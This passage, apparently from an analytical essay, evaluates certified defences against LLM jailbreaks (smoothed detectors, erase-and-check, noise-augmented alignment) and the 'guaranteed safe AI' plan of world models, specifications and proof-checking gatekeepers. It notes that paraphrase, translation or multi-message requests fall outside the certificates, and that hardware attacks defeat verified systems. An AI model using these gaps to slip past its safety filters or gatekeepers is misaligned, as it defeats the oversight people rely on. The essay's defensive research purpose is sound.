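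The GPT-4o detector provably keeps flagging an average request after an attacker changes any two of its tokens. But the system is impractical because its threshold is so low that it would need tens of thousands of runs per prompt to tell whether the share of flagged runs exceeds it. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 10% or 50%, the average number of token changes covered by the guarantee fell to zero. They chose the original threshold by testing harmless prompts, and they caution that these tests can't be used to independently estimate how often the detector would reject such prompts in use.

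They also report an average radius of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B against attacks at the end of a prompt. This figure counts replacements in a prompt that the researchers had already lengthened with padding, and it doesn't certify the detector against an arbitrary added string of six tokens. The noise never changes the first ten tokens. If β is 1, the radius becomes infinite, but only because the detector receives just those ten tokens and ignores everything else the user wrote.

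Hiding more of the text gives a larger radius but leaves the model less to read. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model to cope with missing text. Suppose the noise keeps only 10 of 50 tokens. Two altered tokens are then both hidden in 64% of the copies, so the attacker can influence at most 36% of the votes. Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of one class of attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. They measured this against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could succeed more often wherever the certificate doesn't apply.

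Other certificates cover edits that change the length of the text. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and certifies text classifiers, with high probability, against insertions, deletions and substitutions. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) trains convolutional text classifiers whose scores provably change slowly as the number of edits grows. One run of the classifier is enough for a certificate, as with other Lipschitz networks. On a dataset of news articles, verified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

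### Why counting tokens is a poor measure of meaning

The radii for short prompts can't grow much further and still be meaningful. Chen and colleagues estimated that an average of 3.12 tokens must be removed from a harmful request to make it harmless. A detector that agreed perfectly with human judgement could therefore have an average radius of at most 2.12, because one more change could make the request harmless. The GPT-4o detector, at 2.02, is already close to that limit.

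An attacker can also change every word of a request and keep its meaning. A paraphrase, a translation or a request spread over several messages lies far outside a radius of two tokens. Erase-and-check has the same weakness, since its guarantee depends on the filter recognising the original request in whatever wording the attacker chooses. Shifting a picture by one pixel causes the same problem for image models, but the problem is more serious in text because rewording is so easy.

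These defences also certify only the label that a detector gives to a prompt, not the safety of the language model's answer. Chen and colleagues describe how one could smooth the whole model and have a judge rate each answer, but they expect practical certificates to be hard to obtain. The guarantee would be only as good as the judge, so someone would still have to define what counts as a safe answer.

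### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Supporters of formal guarantees are concerned about the damage that rare failures could do. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, argues that a single mistake by a future autonomous system may have such large consequences that even a small probability of failure is unacceptable. Tests alone can't easily show that the probability of failure is very small. A system that fails an average of three times in a million uses has about a 5% chance of passing a million independent tests, and real use may differ from the tests.

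A guarantee doesn't have to cover everything the system does. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on research at OpenAI, uses Paul Christiano's idea of "acceptable" behaviour. If a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be satisfied, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make training much harder. Property 3 of ACAS Xu similarly sets a rule for part of the system's behaviour and leaves the rest to training.

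Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general plan with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

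The world model is needed to connect a network's outputs to the outcomes people care about. Bak and Tran's closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu already used a simple model of two aircraft and their sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar models for systems with much wider effects. They expect machine learning to help build these models and would like human experts to audit them.

Some of their examples have specifications that engineers could plausibly write. A language model could translate a program from C to Rust, and a verifier could prove that the two versions behave the same way. A DNA synthesiser could be provably unable to make certain pathogens. For a self-driving car, engineers can define a collision and analyse the car as a whole, even though nobody can define correct recognition of every object.

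### Harm depends on the world outside the network

A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise. "Take two more tablets" may help one patient and kill another, so no fixed set of safe sentences can serve as the postcondition. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule would need a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but proving this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

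Engineers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, such as whether a recommended dose exceeds the standard one. But a system that optimises strongly may find outputs that satisfy the measure and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law and conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is good at planning.

Even a precise rule about the world has to be translated into a rule about the network's numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss this step as the "embedding gap". In ACAS Xu the step is small, because each input is a physical quantity. In a language model, no known box of input numbers corresponds to "requests from someone who is planning a poisoning".

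The other main objection is that a proof may not hold in reality if its world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. This is sound, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With ε = 0.001, it falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% over the same 1,000 steps would require an error probability of about one in 100,000 per step, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of human behaviour.

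Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow a set of human behaviours, with safety required for all of them. This avoids predicting what a person will do, but if the set is too broad, nearly everything counts as unsafe. If the model allows a user to misuse any instruction, for example, no useful instruction counts as safe. Closed-loop verification of ACAS Xu has the same difficulty if the intruder aircraft may try to collide.

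Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But people might not be able to read or check such a model, and they accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that a proof from doubtful assumptions is worth more than extensive testing in the real world, where the unmodelled details are present.

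### Checking outputs instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more convincing reply to the problem of size. Developers can put a small gatekeeper between the network and the world, and let an output through only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. They then don't need a proof about the large network itself. The large model can write the proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it, which is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect. The network can therefore be any size, and people don't need to be able to interpret it.

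This works like the output layers described earlier, with a proof checker in place of a formula. It suits tasks such as translating code, where each output is complete and has a definite property to prove. It is less suitable for conversation, where nobody can state the property to prove. A developer could use another language model as the gatekeeper, like the filter in erase-and-check, but that filter missed 8% of the harmful prompts even without adversarial changes to them.

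A gatekeeper also protects only the route it controls. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not model. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, with devices that provably reveal tampering. This would close some gaps but enlarge the world model, and each added part could contain errors.

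### Results that would change the argument

A proof over a box with hundreds of inputs, for a network that stays accurate, would remove much of the doubt about whether the computation can scale. The accuracy of semidefinite training on boxes had already fallen to 61.7% at five inputs, so progress would be easy to see. For language models, a certificate that covered paraphrases would matter more than extending the certified radius by a token or two.

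Testing the doubts about specifications requires a different experiment. One team could write a formal rule and a gatekeeper for an open-ended task, such as advice about medicines, and a second team could search for harmful answers that pass. If the second team found almost none and the gatekeeper still let through most useful answers, sceptics would have reason to reconsider. Supporters would have reason to become more doubtful if every repair of the rule let new harmful answers through or blocked many more good ones. The same would apply if systems with valid proofs kept causing accidents through errors in their world models, since better verifiers would not prevent those accidents.
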